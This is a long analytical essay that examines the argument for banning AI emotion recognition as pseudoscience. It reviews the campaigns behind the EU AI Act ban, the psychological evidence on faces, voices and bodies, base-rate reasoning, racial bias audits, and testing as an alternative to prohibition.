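# The pseudoscience argument for banning AI emotion recognition

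## What the argument says and who makes it

An emotion recognition system is an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pulse. Companies sell these systems to employers, schools and police forces. Since 2019, digital-rights groups and scholars have asked governments to ban them, arguing that nobody can validly read what people feel from their outward signs and that software that claims to is pseudoscience. Three groups have been prominent: ARTICLE 19, a London organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression; Access Now, which defends digital rights worldwide; and European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association to which Access Now belongs. The argument has had some success. The EU's AI Act now bans emotion inference at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The European Commission's 2021 proposal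 contained no such ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes.

### How the systems work

EPIC (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, outlines the three stages of the process. First, a sensor records a person. A camera may film a face or posture, a microphone may pick up a voice, or a wearable device may measure heart rate, skin temperature or breathing. Software then reduces the recording to features, such as eyebrow position, eye width and whether the mouth is open for a face, or pitch, volume and stress for a voice. Finally, a model compares these features with those in its training data, a large collection of recordings labeled by emotion, and outputs the emotion whose recordings the new one most resembles.

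The output may be a category ("angry", "afraid") or a score. *Emotional Entanglement* (2021), ARTICLE 19's study of the Chinese market, reports that CM Cross, a company in Shenzhen, sells police an interrogation platform with a "tension index". The index's readings include "normal", "moderate attention" and "additional inspection suggested", the last of which is advice to the police rather than an emotion.

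The labels used to train emotion recognition models usually come from people who look at a picture or listen to a clip and name the emotion it seems to show. Most training data therefore record perceived expression (the emotion observers attribute to a face or voice) rather than felt emotion (what the person was actually feeling). A model can predict the observers' labels very well and still be poor at identifying what people feel.

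Some employers have used emotion recognition in hiring. *Artificial Intelligence Is Misreading Human Emotion* (2021), by Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, recounts that in 2014 the company HireVue began to extract fleeting facial expressions, tone of voice and other variables from video interviews, and to compare applicants with an employer's best performers. After criticism, it dropped the facial analysis in 2021 but kept vocal tone. In classrooms, EPIC describes a Chinese system that photographed pupils every second and counted them as "focused" when they looked at the board and "distracted" when they rummaged in their desks. Another Chinese firm combined emotion readings with marks to sort pupils into types, including the "falsely earnest type", who listens attentively but gets bad grades. EPIC lists call centres among the workplaces that have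 adopted emotion recognition, and the company Retorio sells software that coaches customer service staff on their facial expressions. EPIC says that over half of large US employers had adopted emotion recognition by 2023, but its definition includes the analysis of written text.

### Basic emotion theory

Anyone selling a machine that reads emotions from faces needs a list of emotions and a reason to think that faces show them, and the psychologist Paul Ekman supplied both. According to basic emotion theory, which grew out of his work in the 1960s, a few emotions each have a characteristic facial expression that people share across cultures. The usual six are happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, surprise and fear. Ekman and a colleague, Wallace Friesen, added the idea of micro-expressions, very brief facial movements that reveal an emotion the person is trying to hide.

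Ekman's basic emotion theory would appeal to an engineer because, if it is true, there are only a handful of emotion categories, each with a visible signature that is the same everywhere. Reading emotions then means classifying images, which machine learning does well, and one set of labelled photographs will work in every market. However, the industry depends only partly on Ekman. In a submission to the European Commission, Access Now (2021) points out that systems which use voice or gait go beyond Ekman's list of emotions, as do "AI polygraphs" that claim to detect deception. Refuting basic emotion theory would not discredit these systems. Access Now doubts them too, but concedes that nobody had reviewed the evidence on voice and other signals as thoroughly as the evidence on faces.

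Campaigners often cite Ekman against the industry. Access Now quotes an interview in which he described most of what he had seen in the field as "what I would call pseudoscience", and Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings* reports that he now regards the technology as a serious threat to privacy and wants it heavily regulated. Ekman does not withdraw his theory in either remark, since one can believe that faces reveal emotions and also that the products on sale read them badly.

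### The argument in five steps

The campaign documents do not lay their reasoning out formally. Put together from the main ones, it runs like this:

1. Emotion recognition systems claim to infer felt emotion.
2. That inference has no sound scientific basis.
3. Acting on the inference seriously harms people, who cannot disprove the result.
4. Better accuracy, disclosure or safeguards cannot cure this.
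5. Therefore governments should ban emotion recognition systems.

Vendors can deny the opening premise, even though it seems merely descriptive. In EDRi's *Emotion (Mis)Recognition* (2023), Marda of ARTICLE 19 and Jakubowska of EDRi contrast emotion recognition with a heart monitor, which measures only the state of the body, not the mind. Retorio draws a similar line for its own coaching software, which it says only checks facial expressions and so falls outside the AI Act. EPIC replies that the software also suggests to employees how other people may label their expressions emotionally, and that this amounts to emotion recognition. This reply doesn't quite succeed, because how other people would label a face is perceived expression, and the premise would not cover a product that reported only that. An employer who buys the product may still use it to infer what employees feel.

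As an example of harm, Access Now describes police who use the software to pick out aggressive people in a crowd and detain them before they have done anything. These people are detained whether or not the inference was sound. Access Now also cites a study by Lauren Rhue, who found that emotion recognition systems assign more negative emotions to Black people, and reports that cameras in Canon's Chinese offices admitted only smiling workers to certain rooms. Marda and Jakubowska add that people cannot rebut the system's judgments, because the authority that runs it declares the truth about them. An employee whom the software marks as resentful has no equivalent of the blood test that a driver can request to dispute a breath test. The employee can only deny being resentful, and employers buy such software so that they don't have to rely on what employees tell them.

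The same campaigners also hold that inferring people's emotions wrongs them even when the inference is accurate. This rights argument does not depend on the science being bad, but most of the campaign documents do not separate it from the pseudoscience argument.

The remaining claim is that only a ban will do. For most uses, the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act relied on a duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system was operating. Access Now thought this a strange remedy. Disclosure makes sense for chatbots, because the danger is that people will mistake them for humans, but the harms of emotion recognition do not arise mainly from ignorance of it. A worker who knows that a camera is scoring her mood still has to smile for it. EPIC makes the related point that consent means little when a pupil cannot easily change schools.

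If the problem is that the systems make mistakes, the obvious answer is to build more accurate ones. Whether this could work depends on why inferring emotion from outward signs fails now, and "no sound scientific basis" can mean three different things. It can mean that nobody has shown that current products work, which a vendor could answer with a good trial. It can mean that outward signs alone are weak evidence of what a person feels, in which case a better algorithm will not help much, although richer evidence, such as knowledge of the situation, might. Or it can mean that the inference is impossible in principle. Only this last claim rules out every future improvement, and it is by far the hardest to establish.

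### The campaign for a ban

In a 2018 report quoted in The Intercept's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Issue Urgent Warning Against Facial Scanning* (2018), researchers at the AI Now Institute compared emotion recognition to physiognomy, the old practice of reading character from the face, and called the scientific justifications "highly questionable". The institute called for a ban in December 2019, in *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019). According to the institute's *Researchers criticize AI software that predicts emotions*, it wanted to end automated analysis of facial expressions in hiring and other major decisions. It made this its top priority because the science did not justify the technology's use and there was still time to stop its spread. The institute said the field rested on "markedly shaky foundations". Its complaint was about weak or missing evidence,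 and the remedy was proportionate, since companies could still have used the software for less important purposes, such as video games.

ARTICLE 19 went further in January 2021. After examining 27 Chinese companies that supplied emotion recognition for policing, driving safety and education, it asked the international community to ban the technology, from conception and design through to export. Its claims about the science vary in strength. It calls the foundations of emotion recognition pseudoscientific and long discredited, and concludes that they will not become sound with time. In *Emotion recognition technology report*, its summary of the study, it calls the technology only "often pseudoscientific" and says facial expressions "can tell us very little" about feelings, which is a claim that the evidence is weak. In the full study, it also notes that many people think claims about inner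 feelings are impossible to prove or disprove. If so, it is hard to see how scientists have discredited them. The recommendations rely little on the science. ARTICLE 19 tells the Chinese government that researchers "contest" the methods, but gives the rest of the world a different reason, that the technology is inconsistent with human rights standards.

Crawford's article in *Nature* that April is often grouped with calls for a ban, but it only partly belongs with them. *The perils of AI emotion recognition* (Walsh, 2021) reports that Crawford argued for regulation because the technology can draw "faulty assumptions about internal states and capabilities from external appearances". Writing in TIME in August, Crawford spoke of "considerable scientific doubt" and argued that countries should insist on rigorous testing of AI, as many already do for medicines and vaccines. Required testing, rather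 than a ban, is the remedy one would expect from somebody whose main complaint is that the products are unvalidated. Others wanted a ban in only one sector, as in Brookings' *Why President Biden should ban affective computing in federal law enforcement*.

Access Now's submission, from the same month, cites "serious doubts about whether current systems, and even future systems" can do what their makers claim. Its main evidence is the 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who found that facial movements are a poor guide to emotion. Access Now does not treat these doubts as proof that the technology can never work. It would add exceptions to the ban if there were scientific proof that some systems work and if they were also shown not to undermine fundamental rights. In effect, this would put the burden of proof on the sellers. The EU's data protection authorities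 had also recommended a ban, with exceptions for health and research. Access Now would permit research into emotion but no use on patients, whom it wanted to protect from "a pseudoscientific product". It also wanted a wider legal definition, because a heart rate or a gait may not identify anyone uniquely and so might not count as biometric data.

The demand then became common. In May 2022 Access Now, EDRi and the European Disability Forum led the drafting of an amendment to the AI Act. According to EDRi's *The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, it would have prohibited emotion recognition comprehensively, with a limited exemption for technologies that assist disabled people. Access Now's *The EU AI Act proposal* lists the amendment among coalition papers on the Act. The Ada Lovelace Institute had asked that spring for emotion recognition to be added to the Act's list of unacceptable risks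 (EU Reporter, 2022). Before the European Parliament voted in 2023, 76 organisations, including Amnesty International and the AI Now Institute, signed a joint statement, EDRi's *European Parliament*, which called for a ban on inferring emotions and mental states from physical, physiological, behavioural or biometric data.

In February of that year, Marda and Jakubowska made the boldest claim of the campaign. They wrote that people who hope to train the systems until they become accurate fail to see that these technologies "by definition, will never do what they claim to do". As evidence, they cite a US programme that from 2007 taught airport officers to spot deceit in travellers' faces, and whose efficacy the government's own auditors questioned; studies that found micro-expressions too brief to be reliable; and the 2019 review. These findings could have come out differently, so they cannot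 show that the claim is true by definition. That would require a thesis about what emotions are, for instance that a feeling has no identity apart from the meaning a person and a culture give it. Marda and Jakubowska come near to this when they write that emotions "gain meaning through culture", but they do not develop it. If they did, they would have to explain how friends and parents, who also have only outward signs and context to go on, can tell that somebody is upset.

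EPIC makes the claim more cautiously, calling the recognition of emotion from external signs "likely impossible", which is a prediction that evidence can support. It wrote this in December 2024, when the AI Act was already law and the Dutch data protection authority was consulting on how to interpret the new ban. EPIC urged the authority to allow no exceptions and argued for a prohibition in all contexts. Its reasons are that people often look calm or amused when they are angry, to keep the peace, and that Western and East Asian people associate different facial expressions with pain and pleasure, so the same expression might signal opposite feelings in two places. Both facts count against a system that uses only a person's face and has no other information about them. How much they count against a system that also uses the person's voice, pulse and where they grew up depends on how loosely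 feelings and outward signs are connected, which psychologists can measure.

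## Can emotions be inferred from faces, voices and bodies?

The campaigners' main scientific source is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces by Barrett, Adolphs and three colleagues. The team included computer scientists as well as psychologists. The review asks whether anyone can reasonably infer a person's emotional state from facial movements. It concentrates on the usual six emotions of basic emotion theory, which researchers have studied far more than any others. Popular belief links each of them to a facial expression, such as a scowl for anger, a smile for happiness and a wide-eyed gasp for fear.

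A scowl reveals anger only if angry people usually scowl and people who are not angry rarely do. The reviewers call the first condition reliability and the second specificity. Both must also hold across people, situations and cultures, which the reviewers call generalizability. They rate reliability as strong if an expression accompanies its emotion at least 70% of the time, moderate at 40% to 69%, and weak at 20% to 39%.

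Familiar facial expressions, such as a scowl for anger, fell short on reliability, specificity and generalisability. Angry people may smile, laugh or widen their eyes instead of scowling, and people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. Wolters Kluwer notes that Recital 44 of the AI Act lists the same three shortcomings.

Much of the evidence that facial expressions mean the same thing everywhere comes from experiments in which people match a photograph to one of a few emotion words. Barrett and colleagues argue that this method inflates agreement by leaving out other answers. Given a suitable story, people readily call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled". Agreement falls when people can use their own words. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea see the gasping face, supposedly a sign of fear, as a threat. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, 65% called a scowling face angry,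 but they often called frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces angry too. Expressions also vary within a society. *Mismatching Expressions* found differences in facial movement between autistic and non-autistic people. Age may matter less. A review cited in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults* found that older and younger adults do not differ in their spontaneous expressions.

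Defenders of basic emotion theory hold that each emotion has its own facial expression, and they attribute much of this variation to people suppressing or modifying their expressions to suit the company they are in. This may reconcile the theory with the variation, but it does not help an employer. If a worker hides her anger from her manager, the camera records a calm face.

But the reviewers also found that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. Marda and Jakubowska leave this out when they write that the review "found no reliable relationship" between facial expressions and inner states. Their summary is nearly fair if "reliable" is read in the reviewers' technical sense, since the reviewers rate the reliability as weak. But most readers will take it to mean that faces carry no information about feelings, which the reviewers expressly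 reject.

### How often feelings show on the face

In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled experiments that measured both people's emotions and their faces. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 23% of emotional episodes, or 13% when they counted only complete expressions. The correlation between the strength of the emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Squaring this correlation shows that the strength of the emotion accounts for about 9% of the variation in the strength of the expression. An early version of the analysis, which Barrett and colleagues cite, covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants, and its figures were 22% and 0.31.

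Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and add that it would be larger if the main analyses had not left out some relevant studies, such as those that compare the same person in different states. The two sides are applying different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is substantial for a psychologist studying whether emotions and expressions are connected at all, but an employer who wants to know whether a particular worker is angry needs a much closer connection.

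The true connection may be somewhat stronger than these figures indicate. Experimenters usually find out what people feel by asking them, and people may not know or may not say. Such errors make any correlation look weaker than it is. They are also a problem for vendors, who have no better measure of feeling to check their products against.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether actors produce the textbook faces, using 604 published photographs of actors responding to written scenarios. In one scenario, a man in a Porsche backs into a biker's motorcycle. Volunteers rated how far each scenario evoked 13 emotions, and experts coded the actors' facial movements. The actors scowled in about 30% of the anger scenarios, and half of their scowls were in scenarios that were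 not about anger. The expected faces were no more common in intense scenarios. These still photographs of performances show how skilled people convey an emotion, not what anyone felt. Barrett, a leading critic of basic emotion theory, was one of the researchers.

### What a scowl is worth

How far an employer can trust a scowl as a sign of anger depends on how often the worker is angry, as well as on reliability and specificity. In a hypothetical example, software observes a worker at 1,000 moments, she is angry in 50 of them, and the software detects every scowl. She scowls in 22% of her angry moments, the average for predicted expressions in the early version of the Spanish analysis, and in 5% of the others. The 5% is a guess, because most studies do not report how often an expression appears without its emotion. She then scowls 11 times in anger and about 48 times for other reasons. About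 one scowl in five therefore indicates anger, and the software misses 39 of the 50 angry moments.

In general, let *p* be the share of moments in which she is angry, *h* the share of angry moments in which she scowls, and *f* the share of other moments in which she scowls. The probability that a scowl indicates anger is then *ph* / (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

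| Moments when she is angry (*p*) | Scowls when angry (*h*) | Scowls when not angry (*f*) | Probability that a scowl indicates anger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 5% | 19% |
| 5% | 22% | 1% | 54% |
| 5% | 22% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 70% | 5% | 42% |
| 1% | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 22% | 5% | 52% |

Even if she scowled in 70% of her angry moments, which would count as strong reliability, most of her scowls would still come when she wasn't angry. If she were angry a fifth of the time, slightly more than half of her scowls would indicate anger. Anger was about that common in the actors' scenarios (128 of 604), where half of the scowls indicated anger.

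The example also shows that a sign can be better than chance and still untrustworthy. A scowl raises the probability that she is angry from 5% to 19%. That is a good enough reason for a friend to ask what is wrong, but a poor reason for a manager to put a note in her file. A better camera or algorithm would not improve the result, because the example already assumes that the software never misses a scowl or reports one that isn't there.

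The rarer the state an observer is looking for, the worse the problem becomes. The US programme that taught airport officers to spot deceit aimed to catch dangerous travellers, who are very rare. If, hypothetically, one traveller in 100,000 were dangerous and always showed the sign officers look for, and only 1% of harmless travellers showed it, officers would stop about 1,000 harmless people for each dangerous one. According to Marda and Jakubowska, even trained officers thought the programme lacked scientific validity, and the government's auditors called for cuts to its funding. The programme is only indirect evidence about AI, since the observers were human and were looking for deceit as well as emotion.

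### Felt emotion and perceived expression

Some psychologists reply that the critics are attacking a view hardly anyone holds. Dacher Keltner, a leading defender of emotional expressions, has written with a colleague that no set of facial or vocal cues corresponds to "any and every experience of emotion". Keltner, Alan Cowen and others argue that researchers should look beyond six emotions and beyond the face. In a 2019 paper that Barrett and colleagues quote, they count "upwards of 20 multimodal expressions", which may combine the face with signals such as voice and posture, for emotions including embarrassment, pride and awe. If they are right, we should expect weak results from studies of only six emotions and the face, and a system that used more signals could do better. Barrett and colleagues answer that the studies of these further emotions are few and have the same flaws as the older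 ones.

In their most ambitious study, published in *Nature* in 2021, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 facial expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. Each expression tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, which makes it hard to argue that expressions are merely local conventions. But the network learned what each expression looked like from human raters, and nobody asked the people in the videos what they were feeling, so the study measured how expressions are perceived rather than the emotions themselves.

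Hume AI, a company that Cowen founded, reports that in a later study it compared people's facial expressions while they watched videos with the emotions they said they felt. One person's face was only a modest predictor of the average emotional experience a video evoked. Accuracy rose significantly when the researchers combined the faces of many viewers, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. A film studio could use such averages to learn which scenes frighten audiences, but a school that wants to know whether one pupil is bored has only that pupil's face to go on.

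Research on faces has often blurred the distinction between what people feel and what they seem to feel. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, separate three questions: whether people's faces show what they feel, whether observers can tell what they feel, and how observers respond to the way a face looks. Posed photographs can answer only the third, because the person in the picture does not feel the emotion. For some widely used collections, researchers told people which muscles to move, such as wrinkling the nose and letting the lips part to show disgust. Yet two-thirds of the studies of face perception in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used four sources made up mostly of posed pictures, and computer scientists have used them too. Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) found that observers also respond differently to posed and spontaneous expressions.

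*A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* (Adams and Weisbuch, 2026) adds that a picture in such a database counts as angry only because most people call it angry. A vendor that reports 95% accuracy on such pictures has therefore measured only how often its system agrees with human labellers.

Some software struggles even to recognise expressions. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites a test of the commercial program AFFDEX, which identified 91% of happy expressions but only 49% of angry ones and 1% of fearful ones. *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, a study of Korean adults, found that automated scores for positive expressions rose strongly with the joy that viewers of a video reported. Scores for negative expressions were not significantly related to reported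 sadness, perhaps because the sad material was too mild to move people's faces. The software therefore works best on happiness, but the employers and police forces that buy it are often more interested in anger, stress and fear.

### Voices and bodies

Bodily signals need to be assessed separately, because they could reveal emotions more reliably than faces do. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis, the most comprehensive at the time, which found no specific set of bodily changes that reliably accompanies any one emotion. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in other emotional states. Single studies often report patterns that distinguish emotions, but other studies fail to find the same patterns, even with the same methods. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that present instruments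 may be too crude to detect a real pattern. For now, an employer cannot use a racing pulse recorded by a wristband to determine whether the wearer is angry, frightened or just in a hurry.

The case against voice analysis is less developed. Tone of voice carries some emotional information. By 14 months, babies deciding whether to touch an object pay more attention to a caregiver's tone than to the caregiver's face. But the babies need only tell a pleasant tone from an unpleasant one, which is easier than telling fear from anger. Researchers have reported high accuracy for software that recognises emotion in speech, but, as with faces, the labels may record what actors performed and listeners heard rather than what speakers felt. Campaigners who call voice or gait analysis pseudoscience are arguing largely by analogy with faces.

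### Whether context helps

In everyday life, people seldom judge a face without knowing something about the situation. Le Mau and colleagues tested how much this knowledge matters by asking some volunteers to rate the actors' faces alone and others to rate each face together with its scenario. Ratings of the face and scenario together were closer to ratings of the scenario alone (a median correlation of 0.84) than to ratings of the face alone (0.66). People who knew the scenario therefore relied mainly on it, except when rating anger, where the face had more influence.

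Multimodal AI models, which can process words, sounds and images together, could use context in the same way. Barrett and colleagues allow that facial movements, measured together with many other signals and the surrounding situation, "may serve the diagnostic purpose" for which people want them. However, Le Mau and colleagues showed only that context changes observers' judgments, not that it makes them more accurate, because they had no record of what anybody felt. A model with access to context might also hardly need the camera. If its input includes the fact that a worker has just lost a big client, it can predict that she is upset without video of her face. To find out what the face adds, researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with what workers privately report, then remove the video and measure how far the accuracy falls.

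### Whether "pseudoscience" is the right word

The research best supports reading "no sound scientific basis" to mean that outward signs alone are weak evidence of felt emotion. Support for this claim is strong for faces, fairly strong for bodily signals and thin for voices. Only a trial of a particular product could settle whether it works, though a vendor that uses faces alone would need remarkable results to overcome the findings so far. Little evidence supports the claim that inferring emotions from outward signs is impossible in principle. Faces do carry some information about feelings, and averages over many people carry more. Nobody has ruled out that richer evidence could make judgments about individuals reliable.

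"Pseudoscience" usually means a claim that is presented as scientific but ignores scientific findings. The word does not fit research on emotional expression, where psychologists test basic emotion theory, publish results that count against it and argue about what they mean. Van Heijst et al. (2023) treat the theory and its main rival, the theory of constructed emotion, as serious accounts of the same evidence. The word also does not fit every use of the software. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* used automated face analysis to track how expressions spread between people on video calls, and stated explicitly that it was not inferring what anyone felt.

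The word "pseudoscience" fits some of the marketing much better. Barrett and colleagues record that Microsoft promoted its emotion software in 2018 by stating that emotions are "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Psychologists had been disputing that for decades. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, observe that the developers of several such tools took the connection between feelings and faces for granted while researchers were still debating it. A company that sells readings of workers' anger on this basis claims scientific support it does not have. "Unvalidated" is more accurate for products that make no such claim but have never been tested against what people feel.

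## Does a ban follow from weak science?

Governments allow many things that have no scientific basis. Nobody campaigns to ban newspaper horoscopes, for example, because readers can ignore them. If an employer chose staff by star sign, the case for intervening would be stronger, but a government might forbid only the hiring practice and still allow horoscopes. Weak science is a reason for a ban only if people suffer serious harm when others act on the results, and no milder measure would prevent that harm. Campaigners for a ban say emotion recognition meets both conditions, and their opponents dispute both.

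### Useless and invasive at once

Critics call emotion recognition a sham and also an invasion of privacy. Daniel Castro responds in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?*, a 2023 article for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. He argues that the two criticisms contradict each other, because software that fails to detect what people feel does not violate their privacy.

Access Now had already replied in 2021 that a false inference has real consequences. One of its examples is Rhue (2018), *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, which ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Rhue wrote in The Conversation that Face++ rated Black faces twice as angry as white ones on average, and that Microsoft's service scored them as three times more contemptuous. Face++ rated Black players as angrier even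 when they smiled as much as white players, whereas the gap in Microsoft's scores closed as players smiled more. Nobody knows what the players were feeling, but unless the Black players were angrier behind the same smiles, the difference came from the software.

Newer models have the same fault. Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two of them on a large collection of faces labelled by apparent race. Among the faces that the models classified as showing a negative emotion, such as anger or sadness, 23.4% of those seen as white were smiling, compared with 33% of those seen as Black and 37.7% of those seen as Southeast Asian. If an employer used such scores to choose whom to interview, some friendly applicants would be rejected because the software misclassified their expressions.

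Access Now's other example is a Chinese subsidiary of Canon that in 2020 installed cameras that let employees into certain rooms only if they were smiling. A spokesperson said that people are mostly "just too shy to smile" and that the company wanted a more positive atmosphere, according to Fox Business' *Canon will only let smiling employees into its Chinese office*. One worker complained on Weibo that companies were now manipulating people's emotions as well as their time, as Digital Camera World's *Smile for the camera! (Or you can't get into the Canon offices)* reports. The cameras detected smiles, which software does fairly well, and inferred nothing about feelings. A better camera would only have enforced the rule more strictly. Access Now offers the case as part of its answer about flawed inferences, but it illustrates the pressure to perform an expression, which workers feel regardless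 of how well the cameras work.

Castro is right about one kind of harm, since software cannot expose a feeling that it has failed to detect. The other harms vary:

| Harm | If the reading is accurate | If the reading is inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing a feeling that the person wanted to hide | Yes | No |
| Blaming someone for a feeling they do not have | No | Yes, and more often for some racial groups |
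| Pressure to put on the right expression | Yes | Yes |
| Constant recording of faces and voices | Yes | Yes |

Critics can accuse an emotion recognition system of both exposing workers' emotions and misrepresenting them without contradiction, because it can be right about some workers and wrong about others. The pressure on people to change their behaviour doesn't depend on accuracy either, because they respond to what they think the system can detect. EPIC cites a survey in which 58% of students said monitoring made them hold back their honest thoughts, although the survey covered school monitoring in general rather than emotion recognition.

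Some critics exaggerate what the technology can do. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, cites the American senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition to pick out dissidents in public with great accuracy. Sharma calls this "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that repeats sellers' inflated claims. Such criticism makes the products look better than they are, and it may lead to a ban that covers protests but leaves job applicants unprotected. An article in the HKS Student Policy Review, a Harvard student journal, accepts that accuracy is "now very high" and objects to the technology anyway, which is consistent but gives up the pseudoscience argument.

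### If accuracy improves

A ban justified by weak science may lose its justification if the science improves. According to Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, some legal commentators fear that this could happen to the EU's ban, leaving a loophole once engineers fix the technical flaws. *Nothing to Be Happy about* (2021), a law article on consumers' emotions, raised a similar worry before the ban existed. It argued that a legal framework meant to last should not dismiss the technology for being inaccurate today, particularly as companies can now combine many kinds of data.

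Campaigners could answer that the systems will never become accurate. Sharma calls systems "Impossible AI" if no AI could ever perform their task, and provisionally includes emotion recognition among them. But Sharma concedes that claims of impossibility often rely on "philosophical or highly contested arguments", and that many researchers regard the variability of expressions as a problem that can be overcome. The evidence so far shows a weak connection between faces and feelings, but it does not prove that better data could never help.

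Kupiec, who defends the ban, calls inner feelings "inherently unverifiable". If he is right, no vendor could ever prove that its product had become accurate, and the ban would never lapse. But researchers test painkillers by asking patients how much pain they are in, and regulators accept these imperfect answers. Regulators could also accept people's private reports of their feelings in tests of emotion recognition.

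*Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) observes that most work on the ethics of emotion recognition is about who protects the data and where companies may use the software, not who has the final say over what an emotion means. Accuracy does not settle that last question. If a system agreed with volunteers' own reports 95% of the time, an employer might trust it over an employee who denied being resentful, and the better the system's record, the harder it would be for her to be believed.

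This is close to the rights argument, which applies to correct inferences too. Campaigners usually base it on privacy, dignity and freedom of thought. Privacy is the easiest of these to defend, and on privacy grounds an accurate system is worse than an inaccurate one. *Nothing to Be Happy about* notes that the EU's proposed ePrivacy Regulation classed emotions, like medical conditions, sexual preferences and political views, as highly sensitive information, although the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not list emotions among its specially protected data.

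The appeal to dignity depends partly on the science. Marda and Jakubowska object that the systems sort people into "arbitrary categories" that concern the most intimate parts of their lives. Accurate categories would not be arbitrary, so part of this complaint comes from the pseudoscience argument. The complaint about intimacy would remain even if the systems were accurate.

Freedom of thought would provide the strongest protection because it is an absolute right, which no government may override even for a good purpose. Access Now cites the legal scholar Susie Alegre for the view that emotion recognition violates it. But people infer each other's feelings all the time. In Castro's example, a teacher approaches a pupil differently depending on whether the pupil seems sad or scared, and nobody thinks this interferes with the pupil's freedom of thought. Anyone who makes this argument has to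 explain what changes when a machine makes the inference.

Kupiec gives the best explanation. A school has power over its pupils, and even perfectly accurate software would let it base decisions on their feelings, using surveillance they can't see clearly or easily contest. Recital 44 of the AI Act also mentions the imbalance of power, as ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* shows, so the ban has a second ground if the scientific one weakens. But this reasoning applies to institutions with power over people, such as schools, employers and the police. It isn't a reason to ban a video game that gets easier when the player looks frustrated.

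The scientific evidence still matters because rights that are not absolute have to be weighed against other interests. Under European law, a measure that interferes with privacy must serve its purpose, and there must be no less intrusive measure that would work as well. EPIC argues that emotion recognition fails both tests, and that schools worried about distressed pupils could hire more counsellors instead. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) similarly recommends a blanket ban on systems that infer inner behaviour from outward appearance, because their scientific grounds are questionable and their harms outweigh the benefits, "if any benefits at all". Weak science thus removes the benefit that might have justified the intrusion. If accuracy improved, governments would have to weigh the matter again, but the intrusion would also be greater, because the software would expose people's real feelings.

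### Testing instead of banning

Instead of a ban, Castro wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to test products or hold open competitions between them. Sharma points out that American regulators could also use existing powers against companies that make false claims about what their products do. The EU could treat emotion recognition as high-risk, which would require risk management, documentation and human oversight.

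All of these remedies need a good test, and the usual benchmarks do not provide one. Khan and Stinson examined samples from two popular image collections that are supposed to show expressions from everyday life, and judged about 41% of the pictures to be posed, based on signs such as studio backgrounds and recognisable actors. The estimate is rough, but it means that a model's score on these collections (89% and 66% for the two models they tested) is weak evidence of how it would perform in an office.

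A useful test would compare the system's output with what people privately say they feel. It would report false alarms separately for different racial groups and for disabled people, with the emotion as common in the test as it is in real life. It would also have to take place where the buyer means to use the product. EPIC describes an "aggression detector" that its makers trained in a Dutch pub district and sold to American schools, where cheering, loud laughter and coughing set it off. The test would need to include people with something at stake, because workers whose bonuses depend on their mood scores have a reason to fake a smile that laboratory volunteers don't.

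HireVue's decision to stop analysing applicants' faces shows that a validity test can give a company reason to drop a technology. HireVue announced the decision in January 2021, though SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change itself to March 2020. Zuloaga (2021) reports in the company's statement, *Industry leadership*, that HireVue's own research had found that visual analysis correlated far less with job performance than other parts of its assessments did, and added little once the software had analysed the applicant's words. The company was also under pressure from EPIC, which had complained to the Federal Trade Commission a year before the announcement that HireVue's tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias. EPIC says that the company acknowledged the public outcry.

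HireVue tested whether its facial analysis predicted job performance, which it could have done without revealing anyone's feelings. In an audit published at the same time, outside auditors concluded that one of HireVue's assessments worked as advertised "with regard to fairness and bias issues", which does not establish that the assessment measures what it is meant to measure. A government that required testing would have to specify what the tests must measure, or companies would choose a question they could answer.

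Even a rigorous test would establish only how often a product is right on average. A worker whom the product misjudged still could not show that it was wrong about her. Medicines also fail some patients, but those patients can notice and stop taking them. The worker's inability to show the error is the best support for the claim that safeguards cannot remove the harm, but the argument depends on whether she can refuse to be assessed.

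Disclosure does not give people a way to refuse emotion recognition either. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) found that the Commission's proposed duty to inform people was worded no more strongly than existing data protection law, which already required anyone running a camera system to state its purposes on a sign. A shopper who reads the sign can go elsewhere, but an employee has to enter her office to do her job.

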